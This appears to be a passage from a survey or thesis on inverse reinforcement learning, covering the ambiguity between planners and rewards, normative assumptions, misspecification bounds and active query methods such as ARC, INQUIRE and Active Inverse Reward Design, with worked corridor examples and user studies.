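Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof is to choose a planner that outputs the policy whatever the reward is. Without an assumption about the planner, behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward. An agent cannot protect itself by choosing a cautious policy either, because Everitt and colleagues showed that every policy has some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

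Three odd explanations fit any deterministic policy:

- She wants nothing, and her planner outputs π regardless.
- She gets a reward of 1 for each action she takes and 0 for any other, and her planner looks only at the immediate reward.
- She gets −1 for each action she takes and 0 for any other, and her planner picks the lowest immediate reward.

If a sensible explanation fits the expert's behavior, so does one in which she wants the exact opposite and plans as badly as the first explanation assumes she plans well.

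### Whether more environments help

Armstrong and Mindermann warn that watching the person in many tasks may not remove this ambiguity. In the corridor example, whether it does depends on the explanation. A perfect expert who values x at 1 and y at 0.5 and starts from cell 1 goes to x in the six-step corridor and to y in the ten-step one.

Under the second explanation, fitted to the six-step corridor, she is rewarded for stepping towards x in cell 1. If her reward and planner stay the same, she should also take that step in the ten-step corridor, but she does not. The third explanation fails in the same way, so a second environment is enough to rule out both.

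The mirror image still fits her choices in both corridors. Suppose x is worth −1, y is worth −0.5, and she picks whichever action gives the lowest total. In the six-step corridor she compares −0.656 for x with −0.5 for y and goes to x. In the ten-step corridor she compares −0.430 with −0.5 and goes to y. Minimising the negative of a reward is the same as maximising the reward, so both predict the same behaviour in every environment. The first explanation also still fits if her planner may depend on the environment, because the planner can then list what she does in each one.

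The theorem about two environments also relies on an assumption about the expert. The formula of Cao and colleagues links the reward r to the expert's policy, the value function v and the entropy weight λ. Reversing the signs of r, v and λ together leaves the equation true in every environment. Two environments determine the reward only because the learner assumes that λ is positive, meaning that the expert takes better actions more often.

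### Why a preference for simple explanations is not enough

Most people would dismiss these explanations as contrived, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a preference for simplicity would rule them out. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any explanation determines the policy, since one can compute p(R), so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The odd explanations are almost that short because they consist of the policy plus a few lines of code. The mirror image only adds two minus signs. A realistic explanation has to specify which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger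 for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that separates bias from taste would have to include such details.

The argument has two weak points. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd explanations are short, given a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that realistic ones are longer. They also treat two explanations as comparable if their lengths differ by at most a constant, but under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves the probability, so a ten-bit difference means odds of about 1,000 to 1. The result shows that such a prior is not guaranteed to favour the right reward, but not that it makes a reward and its opposite equally likely.

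### Assumptions that do help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions about the reward, or about what counts as a mistake, that no observation can supply. They call these normative assumptions. The weakest useful one is that the person does better than chance by her own standards. This rules out the mirror-image explanation, in which she has the opposite reward and systematically acts against it. The Boltzmann model includes this assumption by taking β to be positive.

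A stronger assumption is that the person's bias is on a list of possible biases. If the learner allows the person in the corridor to see any number of steps ahead, only a horizon of three steps fits what she does from cells 1 and 2. The learner then infers that y is worth between 0 and 0.81, a wide range that contains the true value of 0.2. Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann cite, inferred preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. The method fails if the person's real bias is not on the list.

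The learner can also study how the expert plans in tasks where it already knows what she wants. The known task rewards of Amin and colleagues could be used for this. For example, a driver who parks when the task is to park is evidently not minimising her reward. This approach assumes that the expert plans the same way when she pursues her own goals.

The learner can also ask people other than the expert what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree when they judge each other's irrationality, and infer that people must share some normative assumptions. But such judgements differ between cultures, and people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

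### When the assumed model is nearly right

A learner may not need the exact planner if its model is close. Villin and colleagues prove this for a narrow class of errors. Suppose a single reward, close to the true one, explains the person's behaviour in every environment on the list. An agent's loss in environment P after k rounds is then at most of order

g_k(P) β_k² + ε_mis.

The first term comes from the transfer theorem and shrinks with more demonstrations. The second, ε_mis, is the person's largest loss in any listed environment, measured by her true reward, and it does not shrink. With enough demonstrations, the agent therefore does about as well as the person it learned from.

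A human expert may be slightly mistaken about the task, or her choices may be more or less random than the learner assumes. In the building where y in the second room is worth 0.5, suppose the learner assumes η = 4 but the person's η is 3. She takes y on 82% of visits instead of the 88% that η = 4 would produce, so the learner infers that y is worth 0.375. An agent with that reward loses 0.0042 per visit to the second room, however many demonstrations it has seen. After about 30 demonstrations in that room, this loss exceeds the average loss from sampling error.

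The proof requires the two rewards to be within 1/R of each other. In this example R is 8, so the difference of 0.125 is just small enough. In Villin and colleagues' experiments R was 202,000, so for reward weights of length 1, the learner would have to know η to within 0.0005%. As with the length of the first phase, the real requirement is probably much looser.

The person who sees only three steps ahead is outside this class. When she always starts in cell 1, a learner that assumes she is a perfect expert can explain all her choices with one reward, but that reward puts y at about 0.77 instead of 0.2. An agent with that reward copies her mistake in the ten-step corridor, where it steps from cell 1 onto y and loses 0.230 under her own reward. ActiveVaR would certify this agent as safe, because that step is optimal under every reward the learner still considers possible.

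### Judging a robot's behaviour

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not plan or perform themselves. In Cui and Niekum's ARC method, the robot shows the user a path, and the user divides it into good and bad segments. To choose the path, the robot samples reward functions from its posterior and computes an optimal path for each. For each action on a path, it estimates how much the posterior would change if the user labelled the action good and how much if she labelled it bad, then averages the two, weighted by the predicted probability of each label. It sums these averages along the path with a discount factor of 0.9 per step and shows the path with the highest total.

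The 2018 tests used a simulated user, which labelled each action according to the optimal policy. In 8 × 8 grids, an eight-step path needed two cuts on average. A learner that used the entropy rule of Lopes and colleagues to ask for the best action in eight states did better per round than ARC at first, because naming the best action gives more information than rejecting a bad one. ARC did better per unit of effort, but Cui and Niekum counted one cut as the same effort as one demonstrated action and left out the time a person would need to watch the path and decide where it goes wrong.

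The model of the user is also flawed, because it sets the probability of a "good" label equal to the Boltzmann probability of the action. If all four actions in a cell are equally good, each has a probability of 25%, so the model assigns a 75% chance that the user will label a good action bad.

### Advice about many states at once

Odom and Natarajan (2016), in *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner ask about a whole group of states. For example, it can ask what to do at yellow lights in general rather than at one particular yellow light. The adviser names actions to prefer and to avoid, and this advice adds inequalities to a linear programme like Ng and Russell's.

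The learner groups states in which the demonstrator behaved similarly. It scores each state by a weighted sum of two entropies, one for the demonstrator's actions and one for the policy it has learned so far, and asks the adviser about the group with the highest average score. The adviser supplies the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann call for. If a driver rolls through stop signs, her demonstrations suggest that she prefers to, but the advice to stop completely marks this as a mistake.

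However, the selection rule targets inconsistent behaviour. A driver who rolls through every stop sign is consistent, so the first entropy is close to zero. The second may also be low, because the learner has fitted its reward to the same behaviour. The learner might then never ask about stop signs.

Odom and Natarajan tested the method in three simulated tasks (a grid with obstacles, sailing and traffic lights) and on a real drone. They made the demonstrators err systematically in some states and assumed that the adviser was always right. They do not report how many people took part. In the simulated tasks, advice about groups improved the policy faster than advice about single states or randomly chosen ones. On the drone, where 40% of the demonstrated actions were noisy, they compared the method only with no advice, and the method helped. Performance fell when they moved states into the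 wrong groups, so the benefit depends on good grouping.

### Choosing between reward functions

A person designing a reward function may forget something that makes no difference in the environment she is looking at. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is programming a flight-booking assistant. The best flight on offer costs $7, has no stops and leaves in the daytime. Her reward function penalises price and stops, and the assistant picks the right flight, so she never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights.

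Their learner offers her a small set of reward functions and asks which is best. In the example, one leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight, and neither leads to the $7 flight, so her choice shows how much she dislikes flying at night. The learner assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational and judges each reward function by the true value of the behaviour it produces. It selects the set for which it expects her answer to give the most information about her true reward, after subtracting the randomness of that answer, as Bajgar and colleagues do for demonstrations.

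Asking the expert to compare suboptimal behaviors can replace designing a new environment. In the six-step corridor, a perfect expert goes from cell 1 to x whether y is worth 0.2 or 0.5. But one could ask her to compare an agent that steps onto y with one that waits four steps and then walks to x. The wait lowers the value of x to 0.430, as in the ten-step corridor, so she will prefer the first agent if y is worth 0.5 and the second if it is worth 0.2. Such comparisons do not help with features that are missing from the environment. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing environments to include them.

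The answers again came from a simulation, and the learner knew β. It asked 20 questions about flights or grid navigation, and Mindermann and colleagues tested the inferred reward in 100 new environments. Well-chosen questions led to much lower regret than random ones. Small sets, even when picked at random, also had an advantage over a single choice from all the reward functions. The single choice was more informative at first, but the small sets overtook it after as few as five questions.

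### What a question costs

INQUIRE (Fitzgerald et al., 2022) chooses between demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes-or-no judgements. For each type of question, the learner finds the most informative example and divides its expected information by log λ, where λ is the effort assigned to that type. It then asks the question with the highest result. Callaghan gives this rule in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (2023), a master's thesis that includes the joint work on INQUIRE.

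Taking the logarithm of effort makes differences in effort count for much less. A demonstration is assigned four times the effort of a yes-or-no judgement (20 against 5), but the learner chooses it once it is more than 1.86 times as informative, which is the ratio of log 20 to log 5. This ratio also depends on the units of effort. If the same efforts were written as 200 and 50, it would fall to 1.35. Dividing informativeness by effort itself, rather than by its logarithm, would avoid both problems.

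In the simulations, the learner usually asked for one demonstration and then for comparisons. When the rule took effort into account, the learner asked more yes-or-no questions. INQUIRE learned better on average than methods limited to one type of question, especially when every question had to start from the same state. But the simulated teacher always gave the best answer it could find, and the researchers assigned the effort figures rather than measuring them.

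Callaghan's thesis also contains a separate study with 11 people. Each taught a simulated agent to arrange pizza toppings and to land a spacecraft, answering ten questions per session. The agent chose the type of question by expected information alone, ignoring effort. Callaghan compared a reward function that had only a weight for each feature with one that also had an ideal value for each feature, such as a preferred speed.

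Both versions worked well for the pizza. For the spacecraft, the version with ideal values did better, and the simpler one got worse as the session went on. This decline may have come from a restriction on the agent rather than from the participants. The agent had to choose from 2,200 stored trajectories because computing new ones took minutes, and simulated teachers produced a similar decline when Callaghan gave them the same restriction. The study did not measure how much the selection rule helped, because it did not include an agent that asked random questions.

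### Recent studies with people

Researchers need to know the true reward to measure how accurately a learner infers it, so they often assign participants a set of preferences. Callaghan gave each participant a target pizza. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) had participants in its user study teach a robot to carry coffee with the mug upright, close to the table and away from a laptop and a person. They saw three examples of good behaviour, then answered ten comparison questions in each of two tasks. The study tested whether better prior beliefs and explanations of the questions improve the inferred reward. Assigning preferences can reveal errors in people's answers, but these may differ from the errors people make about their own preferences.

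People may also change how they teach in response to the questions. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) examined this with 26 participants. Each first gave the ten demonstrations they thought would help a robot most. The robot then asked for ten more while it was learning, using one of two selection methods. The study covered learning from demonstrations in general rather than inferring rewards, but the same issue affects Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the demonstrator follows a fixed policy. If the questions change how someone demonstrates, the learner should not treat early and late demonstrations alike.

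No published study appears to have had people give demonstrations in environments that a learner chose to resolve ambiguity about their reward. The closest is a 2026 study by Tung and colleagues, in which 25 participants compared trajectories that the learner had generated in designed environments, rather than acting in those environments themselves. The participants reported a lower mental workload with CRED than with earlier methods and preferred using it.

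In such a study, a person would need practice to adapt to new dynamics, while a simulated expert adapts at once. In the two-room example, the most informative second environment swapped the "stay" and "switch" buttons. A person who wants to be in room B but keeps forgetting the swap would go on pressing "switch" in room A 71.1% of the time. Someone who likes pressing those buttons would do exactly the same, so the learner would infer the wrong reward.
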